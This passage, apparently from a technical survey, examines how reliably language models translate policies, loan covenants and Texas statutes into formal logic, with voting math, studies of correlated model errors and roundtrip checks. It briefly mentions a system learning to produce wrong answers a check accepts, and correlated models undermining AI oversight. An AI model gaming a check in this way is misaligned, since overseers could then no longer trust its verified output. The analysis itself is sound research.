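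AudAgent compiles the records into finite automata instead of using an SMT solver. These are simple machines that move from one state to the next as the agent collects data, uses it and passes it on. If the agent does something the record doesn't allow, the automaton gets stuck and AudAgent reports a violation, as it does when the agent handles sensitive data that has no record. AudAgent therefore raises false alarms when the vote wrongly discards a permission, and it can give false approvals when the vote keeps a wrong one.

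To test the voting, Zheng and colleagues had four models extract the privacy policies of four AI companies and kept the data categories that at least three models found. The table gives the number of categories each model found and how many of them survived the vote:

| Privacy policy | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10 of 12 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 7 | 10 of 10 |
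| OpenAI | 10 of 13 | 10 of 12 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 11 |
| Gemini | 12 of 20 | 12 of 17 | 11 of 13 | 12 of 12 |
| DeepSeek | 11 of 12 | 11 of 11 | 5 of 6 | 11 of 11 |

The experiment had no list of correct categories, so it measures agreement among the models rather than accuracy. The majority's answer was also not always better than a single model's. OpenAI's policy mentions temporary chats in its section on data retention, but only DeepSeek's output included that category, so the vote discarded it.

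Zheng and colleagues also used the result of the vote to estimate each model's accuracy, which ranged from 0.82 for Gemini to 0.98 for DeepSeek. This estimate counts the temporary-chat category as a mistake by DeepSeek. If all four models had made the same mistake, the estimate would have counted it as a success for each of them.

### The voting theorem

The theorem gives the probability that an item belongs in a perfect policy model, given how many extractors voted for it. The proof doesn't depend on how the item is used afterwards, so the theorem applies to a formula for a solver as well as to a record for an automaton.

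Suppose M extractors each judge independently whether an item is right, and each judges correctly with probability α. If m of them vote for the item and it is right, then m extractors judged correctly and M − m were mistaken. If the item is wrong, it is the other way round. The probabilities of seeing this vote in the two cases are:

if the item is right: (M choose m) × α^m × (1 − α)^(M − m)

if the item is wrong: (M choose m) × (1 − α)^m × α^(M − m)

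By Bayes' rule, the odds that the item is right after the vote are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of these two probabilities. Zheng and colleagues assume even odds before the vote, so only the ratio remains:

odds = (α ÷ (1 − α))^(2m − M)

probability right = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − α) ÷ α)^(2m − M))

With α = 0.8, each vote for the item multiplies the odds by four and each vote against divides them by four. If all three extractors agree, the odds are 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. If two out of three agree, the odds are 4 to 1, or 80%, which is no better than asking a single extractor. AudAgent's threshold of three out of four gives odds of at least 16 to 1, or 94%.

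The theorem assumes that the extractors err independently, are equally accurate, and give yes-or-no answers, and that the item is as likely to be right as wrong before the vote. The last assumption is easy to change. If only one in ten candidate items is right, the odds start at 1 to 9, and three votes raise them to 64 to 9, a probability of 88%.

Equal accuracy also assumes that a model is as likely to miss a real record as to invent a given false one. An extractor that reads a long document probably misses records more often than it invents them. Suppose each of four models misses a real record 20% of the time but invents a given false one only 2% of the time. A record that only one of them found then has a 25% chance of being real, compared with 6% under the theorem. It would make sense for a person to check such a record before discarding it.

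### When all the voters err together

Independence is the most doubtful of the four assumptions. Zheng and colleagues call it idealised because different models may share training data, but they argue that models differ enough for independence to be a useful approximation.

Even a small departure from independence makes a large difference. Suppose three extractors are still right 80% of the time each, but in 5% of cases something misleads all of them at once. In the other 95% they err independently, at a rate e that keeps each extractor's total error at 20%:

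0.05 + 0.95e = 0.20, so e ≈ 0.158

All three are right with probability 0.95 × 0.842³ ≈ 0.567. All three are wrong with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158³ ≈ 0.054. The wrong share of unanimous results is therefore:

0.054 ÷ (0.054 + 0.567) ≈ 8.7%

With fully independent errors it was 1.5%. The same calculation for larger groups gives:

| Voters | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, 5% shared errors | Unanimous result wrong, independent errors | Unanimous result wrong, 5% shared errors |
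|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.4% | 11.4% | 1.5% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 7.9% | 0.1% | 11.1% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 5.3% | under 0.001% | 25.8% |

Adding voters can't push the majority's error below 5%, because every voter fails on the same 5% of cases. If all the voters must agree, the accepted results become less reliable as the group grows, because a single independent error prevents unanimous agreement on a correct answer, while an error shared by every voter is always accepted. With eleven voters, only 19% of results are unanimous, and about a quarter of those are wrong.

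The calculation assumes that each new voter has the same blind spot as the others. A model without it would keep the vote from being unanimously wrong, so one very different model may help more than several similar ones. The 5% is only an example, and measuring the real rate requires texts with known correct translations.

### Agreement on a wrong formula

An extractor that writes formulas can be wrong in many ways. In the meal policy from the first section, it might drop the client exception, reverse an inequality, copy the wrong amount or attach the exception to the cap. Suppose there are ten equally likely wrong formulas for a rule, and two independent extractors are each wrong 20% of the time. Both will be wrong 4% of the time, but they will write the same wrong formula only 0.4% of the time.

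Two matching formulas are therefore better evidence than two yes votes, provided the errors are independent. By the same reasoning, when two extractors write the same wrong formula, their errors probably have a common cause. If such a cause leads both to the same mistake in 5% of cases, as in the example above, it accounts for about 95% of their matching errors. The cause might be an ambiguous sentence, an exception many pages from its rule, or a habit both models learned from similar training data.

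AudAgent's simplified records give less of this protection. If two models are both wrong about whether a company collects data directly or indirectly, they will always agree, because only one wrong value is possible.

Formulas can be hard to compare, as *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with the sentence "Every student passed some exam." One formula can treat passing as a relation between a student and an exam, another can treat "passed some exam" as a single property of a student, and a third can say that the student got a sufficient grade. All three can be correct, but a solver can't show that they are equivalent unless somebody tells it how their terms are related.

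Extractors therefore need a shared vocabulary, like the variables that Amazon's service gives its translators, before their disagreements mean much.

### From one rule to a whole policy

A policy usually has many rules, and small error rates add up. If 36 rules each pass a unanimous vote and are right with probability 98.5%, and their errors are independent of each other, the probability that all of them are right is:

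(64/65)³⁶ ≈ 57%

If 8.7% of unanimous results are wrong, as in the example with shared errors, the chance that the whole policy is correct falls to about 4%. Raising that chance to 95% would require each rule to be right with probability 99.86%.

Errors in different rules may well be related. For example, an extractor that misreads a definition can get every rule that uses it wrong. Such clustering would leave more policies free of errors but put several errors in the others. It wouldn't change the average number of wrong rules, which is about 0.6 per policy of 36 rules at the 1.5% error rate and about 3 at the 8.7% rate. For the 1,467 rules that Amazon's service extracted from a single document, even the lower rate would mean about 23 wrong rules.

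How much this matters for a particular case depends on the verdict. An UNSAT verdict depends only on the rules in its unsatisfiable core. If the core contains two rules, the probability that both are right is 97%. If they are, and the system translated the case correctly, the verdict holds whatever mistakes the other rules contain. A SAT verdict, however, depends on every rule that might apply to the case.

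### What ensembles have gained in practice

Using several models reduces errors in practice, but the published gains are hard to attribute to voting alone. *CAPE* (Ball, 2025) presents a method for training language models to follow written policies. Another model parses each answer into a structured graph of its claims, calculations and citations, and a program checks the graph against the policy. Ball reports that combining several models reduced the parsing error from 3.2% to 1.4%, but gives no details of the experiment.

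Three independent models, each with an error rate of 3.2%, would produce a wrong majority only 0.3% of the time. If Ball combined three models by majority vote, the models probably shared most of the remaining errors. The 3.2% figure also concerns parsing a model's answers, which may be easier than translating a policy.

*TEXT2NGAC* (Habib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to policy translation. It turns sentences about computer access into a graph of permissions, prohibitions, group memberships and automatic responses to events. One model handles each sentence first. If it reports low confidence or produces badly formed output, several other models vote on what type of rule the sentence contains. Later steps extract the rule and correct inconsistencies.

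On three collections of sentences, the full system extracted between 97.3% and 99.6% of the rules exactly, 13 to 19 percentage points more than the single model. On a fourth, the single model got 98.9% right and the full system gained 0.2 points. These gains come from the vote and the later corrections together.

The results for classifying sentences show the vote's contribution more clearly. Accuracy rose from 64.8% to 98.1% on documents about a conference-management system, but only from 62.7% to 69.3% on documents about university course registration. In the course-registration documents, the first model often mistook a permission for an automatic response because the sentence had the form "If X occurs, the system will Y".

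The first model misclassified 28 of the 75 course-registration sentences, but only 17 sentences went to the other models, so at least 11 of its errors never went to a vote. A later step did much better by checking whether each extracted rule had the form its type requires. It reclassified 21 sentences and raised accuracy to 94.7%.

Different models also seem to fail on different sentences, which is when voting works best. Brunello and colleagues say they saw such complementary errors across model families in an earlier study, *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025), and they recommend combining models for this reason. However, models can also share some errors, and since voting removes the complementary ones, the mistakes that remain are mostly shared.

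### Repeated runs of one model

Running one model several times is cheaper than using several models, but every run uses a model with the same training and usually the same prompt. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a trial at Austria's Erste Bank in which Claude Opus 4.8 extracted rules five times from the bank's 90-paragraph lending policy. Each run produced 34 to 36 rules. Of the 37 different rules extracted across the runs, 33 appeared in all five, including all 16 that an expert considered critical.

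This shows that the extraction is stable, but not that the rules are correct, because a model that gets a threshold wrong in the same way every time would look just as consistent. Voboril kept the 36 rules that appeared in at least three runs and chose the version of each rule at random from those runs, so the vote decided which rules to include but not their content.

Ball's figures show that a parser can give consistent answers that are wrong. With randomness turned off, five runs of the parser agreed 99.6% of the time, yet its error rate was 3.2%. Most of its errors must therefore have recurred from run to run, so comparing the runs could not reveal them.

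More randomness doesn't necessarily help. Gemini had found fewer categories in Anthropic's privacy policy than the other models, so Zheng and colleagues ran it on that policy four times at the highest randomness setting. The runs averaged 8.25 records, while each of the other models had found at least ten in a single run.

### Other signs of uncertainty

A vote reduces several translations to a count, but the translations also contain finer signs of doubt. Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, had five models answer reasoning questions by writing programs in SMT-LIB, which the solver Z3 then ran. They sampled five outputs per question and counted how often the programs used each construction in the language's grammar. From these counts they calculated the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the model's choices were:

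H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of times the model used a given construction at a given point. If all five programs express a rule as an implication, the entropy at that point is 0. If three use an implication and two use "and", the entropy is 0.97 bits, which suggests uncertainty in the model about how the sentence is structured.

On logic problems, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy of this kind than a randomly chosen right one more than 93% of the time. The probabilities the model assigned to each word or symbol it wrote, a more common measure of uncertainty, failed to identify the errors. The best signal varied by task, so Ganguly and colleagues combined several. By withholding a small share of answers, they reduced the error rate by 14% to 100%, depending on the task.

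Such a score is useful for deciding which rules a person should review first. It can also show disagreement among the samples that a vote would hide, since a rule that wins three votes to two is accepted even though the model was nearly evenly split. But Ganguly and colleagues measured whether the final answers were right, and a wrong formula can still lead to a right answer. Their samples for each score also came from a single model. If that model omits the same exception from all five programs, the entropy is zero and the rule goes to the bottom of the reviewer's list.

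## Debt covenants in company filings: errors that every model shares

The voting formula in the AudAgent paper assumes that extractors err independently. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, Gun (2026) looked for mistakes that four language models share in an extraction system built for accounting research. The system has no solver and the models only search a text for constraints, so the study isolates the extraction step.

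The constraints are debt covenants, promises that a company makes when it borrows money. Many set a numerical threshold, such as a cap on leverage (debt relative to earnings), and crossing it often gives the lenders more control over the company. A covenant like this is easy to write for a solver, for example as *leverage ≤ 4*, but hard to find in a long annual report.

### Four models and one set of passages

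Gun sampled 15,600 annual reports that US companies filed between 2000 and 2025. Each filing has a main body, and some also include loan agreements as exhibits. Gun used fixed keyword rules to select the passages for the models to read, typically about 12% of a document. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, read the same passages with the same prompt. Two were versions of Google's Gemma, and the others were Alibaba's Qwen and NVIDIA's Nemotron.

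Each model recorded the covenants it found, with the threshold and a quote. A program discarded any record whose quote it couldn't find in the passage and ignored thresholds it couldn't read as numbers. It also set aside records the model had tagged as something other than debt, such as a lease or a regulator's capital requirement. If at least one record remained, the model's answer for that filing was "yes".

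### Why comparing outputs hides a shared error

Gun's lemma starts by splitting each model's output into three parts:

output = true answer + shared error + model's own error

The shared error is the part that all the models have in common, whatever its cause. For two models, a and b, that read the same filing, subtracting one output from the other gives:

output of a − output of b = own error of a − own error of b

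When the models' outputs are compared with one another, the true answer and the shared error both cancel out. Any statistic that depends only on whether outputs match therefore measures how the models differ from one another, and it stays the same however large the shared error is.

For yes-or-no answers, 1 means yes, 0 means no, and an error of 1 flips the answer, so 1 + 1 = 0. One filing in the sample shows how this works. A credit agreement in an exhibit caps the company's leverage ratio at 4.00 to 1.00, but the body of the report gives no figure. The four models' outputs depend on whether the system counts exhibits:

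| Documents that count | True answer | Shared error | Own error | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Body and exhibits | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All four models agree in both rows, but all are wrong in the first. Their outputs in that row are also identical to those for a company with no covenant.

The lemma is simple algebra and holds for any set of extractors. The same reasoning applies to the translations that Amazon's service compares.

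### Counting the exhibits

Gun measured how large a shared error can be by keeping all the extractions and changing only the rule about exhibits. When only the body of each filing counted, each model's answer was yes for 20% to 22% of filings. Counting the exhibits too raised each model's rate by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, but changed the disagreement between any two models by at most 0.30 points. In 310 filings, all four models' answers switched from no to yes. In other filings, the new rule created some disagreements and resolved about as many.

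The rule also changed a result that a researcher might publish. The share of companies disclosing a covenant threshold rose by about 13 percentage points between 2000–2006 and 2020–2025 when only the body was included, but by less than 8 when the exhibits were included too. Under each rule, the models agreed with one another about the trend, so comparing them would not have shown that the choice of rule mattered.

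More elaborate statistics didn't help. When the exhibits were included, Cohen's kappa rose for every pair of models and Gwet's AC1 fell for every pair, though both are standard measures of agreement that correct for chance.

### Agreeing on yes and agreeing on no

Since the outputs couldn't show who was right, Gun had two stronger language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, read 420 of the filings in full. They didn't use the selected passages or the extraction prompt. The table gives the results with exhibits counted:

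| Answers of the four models | Filings read | Filings with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All yes, but only because of exhibits | 100 | 98 |
| All yes, other filings | 40 | 40 |
| Mixed | 60 | 48 |
| All no, debt exhibit attached | 60 | 11 |
| All no, no debt exhibit | 120 | 5 |
| All no, keyword rules found no passages | 40 | 0 |

The readers found a threshold in 138 of 140 filings where all four models answered yes, and in 16 of 220 where all four answered no. After weighting the groups by size and adding 50 misses found by a separate check, Gun estimates that 5.2% of the unanimous noes are wrong, with a 95% interval from 2.5% to 9.2%. Unanimous noes are so common that the wrong ones make up about one in eight of all filings that state a threshold. No combination of the four models' answers can recover those filings, because none of the models flagged them.

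There is good reason to trust a unanimous yes more than a unanimous no, because a yes comes with a quote from the filing. The models can all be wrong about a yes only if they misread a clause that really exists, and a person can check the answer by reading the quote. Any step that loses the clause will produce a no, and checking that answer means reading the whole filing. The sample is too small to measure the difference precisely. Finding no errors in 40 ordinary unanimous yeses is still compatible with an error rate of almost 9%.

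Gun fitted the Dawid–Skene model, which estimates the extractors' accuracy from their agreement alone and assumes that they err independently given the true answer. The model was badly overconfident about the noes. When four extractors answered no, it put the probability that the filing states a threshold at less than 0.01%.

### Where the 16 missed covenants went

Gun traced all 16 misses to rules that the four models shared. In five cases, the keyword rules didn't select the passage with the covenant. In two, the threshold was a formula (a base amount plus a share of future income), but the program counted only plain numbers. In one, all four models found the covenant, but its sentence ran across a page break. Their quotes left out the page number in the middle, so the program couldn't match them to the text and threw out all four records.

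The other eight were clauses that fit Gun's definition of a threshold, but the prompt either had the models record them elsewhere or didn't cover them. Five set a level that triggers a covenant or some other consequence, two tied dividends or similar payments to a financial measure, and one required the company to pay its revolving loan down to zero for 30 days a year. If only ordinary covenants count, meaning those a borrower must meet at every test date, the error rate among unanimous noes falls from about 5% to about 1%.

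These eight are arguably a mismatch between two definitions rather than a failure of the models. The distinction matters little to someone checking a company against its loan agreement, because the company has to obey those clauses either way. Whoever writes the extraction prompt decides what counts as a rule, and every model applies that definition.

The 5% rate depends on two readers that are also language models. They agreed on 410 of the 420 filings, and Gun settled the other ten, but by the lemma, their agreement can't prove them right. If both readers overlooked a covenant that the four extractors had also missed, the true rate is higher than 5%. As a check, Gun labeled 40 clauses without seeing the readers' answers. Of the 30 whose status was already settled, Gun agreed on 24, disagreed on two and left four undecided.

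### A missing covenant and a false SAT

If all the extractors miss the cap on leverage, a solver that checks a company against the extracted covenants can return SAT even when the company is in breach of the cap, just as it did for the $250 dinner when the extractor dropped the cap from the meal policy. Voting on individual rules can't prevent this, because the vote only covers rules that at least one model extracted.

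Gun's figures probably understate how often this would happen. A filing counts as a yes once a model finds a single threshold, but the solver needs all of them. If a loan agreement has four covenants and every model finds the same three, Gun's measure records a correct unanimous yes.

In 56 filings in Gun's second experiment, all four models also extracted a debt covenant but tagged it as something other than debt, usually as a regulator's capital requirement, so the program set it aside. The prompt may have contributed, because its list of regulatory terms included capital and liquidity requirements, which ordinary loan agreements also impose.

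### Independent programmers with the same bugs

Long before language models, N-version programming relied on the assumption that independent work produces independent errors. In this method, several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes the majority's output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the first large test of this assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system from one specification, without discussing their work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all of them on a million more.

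Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed fewer than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 126. About half of the faults affected more than one program. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer left out the 180-degree case. Programs from both universities shared faults.

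Supporters of the method objected. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed the work. The original paper concluded only that the method may still work but may be less reliable than the theory predicts.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems instead of the students. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the first 200 tests. In the million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected. Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. The programs had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be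 larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still helped, since a single program failed 387 tests on average and a majority vote of three failed 131. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of the 387, and two better programs can outvote it. About two thirds of the groups of three never failed. The rest failed about 416 tests each on average, and nearly all of these were the same shared failures.

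These shared errors have a different origin from Gun's. The programmers worked directly from the same specification, without a keyword rule or filter. Knight and Leveson believed that the specification was clear and that some parts of the task were harder than others. Such errors are harder to remove because there is no faulty shared step to correct.

### Do language models think alike?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and of 349 models to another 12,032. When two models were both wrong on the first set, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the second set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors.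 More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance, so they subtracted the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend.

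Both studies used models that newer ones have long since surpassed, and the trend may not have continued or hold for every task. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* and found that the stronger models' failures were more distinct from those of the other models.

The closest of these tests to checking a translation is one by Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli converted the average correlation between their errors, 0.391, into a number of independent votes:

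effective votes = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

By the same formula, an unlimited number of such models would be worth only about 2.6 votes. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of these errors are debatable, because the answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people chose, and people often disagreed. But on the sentence pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were still worth just 2.7 votes.

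### How much variety helps

One way to try to reduce shared errors is to vary the extractors' models, prompts or selections of text. Using different models helps. Nogueira and colleagues had language models write programs for 224 problems and took a majority vote among five programs at a time. When the programs came from different models, the vote achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% when all five came from the same model.

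How much a different model can contribute depends on its accuracy as well as its independence. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36, both accept 9.8% of them. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Lowering each model's error rate to 15% instead, with ρ still at 0.36, reduces it to 6.8%.

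This example uses the correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured for models from the same family and from different families. They used simple classifiers to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. In their data, mixing families lowered the rate of shared false acceptances only from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier, and raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. So a company may gain nothing by replacing one of its extractors with a less accurate model for the sake of variety.

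The evidence is mixed on whether varying the prompts helps. In Nogueira and colleagues' test, combining different prompting styles barely improved the vote. Kohli's panel was worth about 2.2 votes whether or not the prompt was reworded, and asking the models to reason step by step reduced it to 1.9. But *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that twelve different prompts caught errors in proofs more reliably than the best single prompt repeated twelve times. In *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (2025), having one model answer several interpretations of a yes-or-no question often worked better than asking several models.

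These results may be compatible, because the twelve proof-checking prompts looked for different kinds of error, whereas Kohli's prompts asked the same question in different words. Gun's eight omitted clauses fit this explanation. Rewording the prompt would probably not have found the dividend limits, but a second prompt asking for restrictions on payments might have.

Even with a good mix of models, a majority vote can discard correct answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. Disagreement was therefore a useful warning, and a system would make better use of it by sending every disputed answer to a person than by letting the majority decide.

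Gun's study shows that a new model is more likely to produce such a warning when the other models have misjudged a passage than when the system doesn't count the document containing the covenant. A new model can correct the misjudgment, but it can't report a covenant from an uncounted document. Gun later ran two more models on the same passages. Of the 310 filings where counting exhibits had switched all four original models' answers from no to yes, 270 switched for all six. Of the 56 filings where all four had wrongly tagged a debt covenant, all six made the mistake in only 12. Some decline was likely in both groups, since Gun had selected them because the first four models agreed, but the difference between them is large.

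Gun didn't test different text selections, the obvious remedy for that second problem, and all six models read the same passages. The full readings give only a rough idea of the possible gain. Better selection could have helped with five of the 16 misses, while the other eleven needed changes to the prompt or the program.

Gun recommends that researchers always read a sample of the filings on which the models agree. If 5% of the unanimous noes are wrong, reading 59 of those filings at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missed covenant.

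## Texas statutes: translating rules into logic and back

A roundtrip checks a formula without needing a second extractor to produce its own version. A language model translates the formula into English and then back into logic, and a solver checks whether the new formula means the same as the original. Amrollahi and colleagues tested this method on Texas traffic and wildlife law.

### The roundtrip and its repair

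The roundtrip has three steps, each a separate call to a language model. The first turns a rule into a formula. The second describes the formula in English without seeing the rule, and the third turns that description into a new formula without seeing the rule or the first formula. All three use the same fixed vocabulary, which Amrollahi and colleagues drafted by hand and expanded with a language model. The solver then looks for a situation in which the two formulas differ. The rule passes if the solver returns UNSAT, meaning the formulas are equivalent, and fails if it returns SAT.

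When a rule fails, a language model reads the rule, the description and both formulas, and identifies the first step that changed the meaning. It also explains the mistake, referring only to that step's input and output. Another model call uses the explanation to rewrite the output, and the system reruns the later steps. It makes up to three repairs per rule.

Suppose the first step correctly translates the approval rule from the meal policy:

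(amount > 50 and not client) → approved

The second step then misdescribes it as "Meals over $50 need approval if a client is present". The third step translates this sentence faithfully, and the solver finds that the two formulas give different results for a $70 lunch with a client. The diagnosis should identify the second step as the source of the error. The repair then rewrites the description and leaves the first formula, which was correct, unchanged.

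Amrollahi and colleagues used 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules. The table shows the share that passed:

| Rules | Model | Before repair | After repair | After repair, with Claude diagnosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% | (same) |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% | (same) |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% | 94.7% |

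GPT-5.2 diagnosed errors poorly. It attributed the error to the first step in 83% of its diagnoses on traffic rules and 97% on wildlife rules. Amrollahi and colleagues had instructed it to examine the steps in order and stop at the first error. When they removed that instruction, the shares fell to 9% and 16%. The best results in the table came from using Claude for diagnosis and GPT-5.2 for everything else.

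Twenty-six rules resisted every repair method for at least one of the models. Amrollahi and colleagues found four recurring difficulties in them:

- **Missing vocabulary.** The fixed vocabulary has no term for something in the rule, and the two formulas replace it with different approximations.
- **Compound conditions.** The rule nests "and" and "or", and the two formulas group them differently.
- **Exceptions.** The description restates an exception as a positive rule, which the third step then turns into the opposite of what the law says.
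- **Thresholds that depend on something else.** A limit varies with another quantity, and the translation often drops the dependency.

### How a dropped condition survives

Now suppose the first step makes the mistake and drops the client exception:

1. The first formula is *amount > 50 → approved*.
2. The description is "Every meal over $50 needs a manager's approval."
3. The second formula is *amount > 50 → approved*.

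The solver returns UNSAT and the rule passes despite the error, because steps two and three preserved the meaning of the first formula. Whenever they do, the second formula will match the first, even if the first is wrong.

The roundtrip can catch a mistake in the first step only if a later step fails to reproduce it. That can happen when a formula is so odd that the model describes a more sensible rule instead, or when a rule is so difficult that the model translates it differently each time. A failed roundtrip is therefore largely a sign that a rule is hard to translate. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* likewise cautions that a roundtrip does not always reliably show whether the original translation was correct.

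Clark and Katz (2026) ran a similar roundtrip check in *FOL-Proof*, using small language models and formulas with one inserted error each. On two collections of short, simple sentences, the check rejected only 22% and 16% of the wrong formulas. On a third collection, with long sentences, it rejected 98.8% of the wrong formulas but accepted only 0.9% of the right ones. This fits the argument above, because the models reproduced short formulas with their errors intact but nearly always garbled long ones. Better models would reproduce both right and wrong formulas more faithfully, so the check would accept more of each.

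Amrollahi and colleagues translate each Texas rule by itself, so an exception in a different section of the code is missing from both formulas. This is another weakness the Texas rules share with the Ryanair policy.

### Measuring drift

Amrollahi and colleagues had no correct formulas to compare with, so they used an automatic measure to estimate how well passing the check predicts a faithful translation. A small language model trained for natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one text follows from another, compared each rule with its English description in both directions. They used its probabilities to sort the rules into six categories: Equivalent, Related, Strengthened, Weakened, Unrelated and Contradiction. They counted Unrelated and Contradiction as drift.

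After repair, rules that failed the check had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as rules that passed, depending on the model and the statute. But across all the repair methods, about 16% of the rules that passed had drifted too.

The measure has a bias that affects both figures. The descriptions tend to repeat the long names in the vocabulary, and the NLI model treats the extra words as extra conditions, so it labels many rules Strengthened even though their formulas are right. This was a good reason not to count Strengthened as drift, but a dropped exception or a missing cap would also normally be labeled Strengthened or Weakened. The drift rate therefore misses nearly all errors that make a formula too strong or too weak.

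Amrollahi and colleagues also chose Unrelated and Contradiction because those two categories separated passing rules from failing ones, so the ratio partly reflects that choice. The Equivalent category differed much less, with 42.4% of passing rules and 38.4% of failing ones.

A small human evaluation avoids these problems. One of the paper's authors, who is trained in formal methods, compared 25 of Claude's formulas with the original rules without seeing the solver's verdicts:

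| Roundtrip | Formulas | Faithful | One detail off | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 14 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| Failed | 11 | 8 | 3 | 0 |

The difference is in the expected direction, but if the four imperfect formulas were distributed at random among the 25, at least three would be in the failing group 21% of the time. One flaw in 14 is also compatible with a true flaw rate of up to about 30%. A formula that is "one detail off" may have a wrong bound or a missing qualifier, either of which can reverse a verdict.

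In the second row, eight of the 11 formulas that failed were faithful, so the error must have come from the description or the second formula. The evaluator also marked which step first lost the meaning in each of the 11 and agreed with the system's diagnosis in seven.

### Repairing until the check passes

Repeated repairs carry the same risk as the repeated revisions in Amazon's service: a wrong formula gets more chances to pass. Suppose a check accepts 60% of right formulas and 30% of wrong ones. Passing it once doubles the odds that a formula is right. If the system gets four attempts with the same chances each time, and the retries never correct a wrong formula, it ends up accepting 97% of the right formulas and 76% of the wrong ones:

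1 − 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.97

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76

Passing then multiplies the odds by only 1.3. *Odds Law* (2026) considers a worse case, in which the system learns to produce the wrong answers that a particular check accepts. Only the check's worst case then matters, not its average error rate.

The counts that Amrollahi and colleagues report make it possible to look for this effect. They tried two simpler repair methods besides the diagnosis, redoing all three steps and rewriting a step chosen at random. Combining both models and both statutes gives:

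| Group of rules | Number | Drifted |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without repair | 258 | 15.1% |
| Failed at first | 195 | 24.1% |
| Passed after repair of the diagnosed step | 120 | 15.0% |
| Passed after all steps were redone | 94 | 22.3% |
| Passed after repair of a random step | 79 | 24.1% |

Rules that passed after a random repair had drifted as often as rules that failed at first, so passing after such a repair was no evidence of faithfulness. Rules that passed after everything was redone had drifted almost as often. After a diagnosed repair, the drift rate was the same as for rules that passed immediately, which suggests that the check stays useful when a diagnosis guides the repair. However, the groups are small enough that these differences could be due to chance, and the measure would miss most dropped conditions.

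The diagnosed repairs also did little to reduce drift. They raised the number of passing rules from 258 to 378 out of 453, but the number of drifted rules only fell from 86 to 80. Many of the repairs never changed the first formula, which is the one a system would use. Claude attributed the failure to the third step in 55% of its diagnoses on traffic rules and 60% on wildlife rules. Repairing that step means rewriting the second formula, which makes the roundtrip consistent without improving the first. Most of these rules probably had a faithful first formula all along and failed because of a later step. The rise in the pass rate from 57% to 83% is therefore not evidence of a similar rise in correct formulas.

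Repairs to the third step may also make the two formulas less independent. The diagnosing model has access to the first formula when it explains what is wrong with the second. Its explanation isn't supposed to mention the first formula, but it could still lead to a rewrite that is more like the first formula.

### Comparing the description with the source

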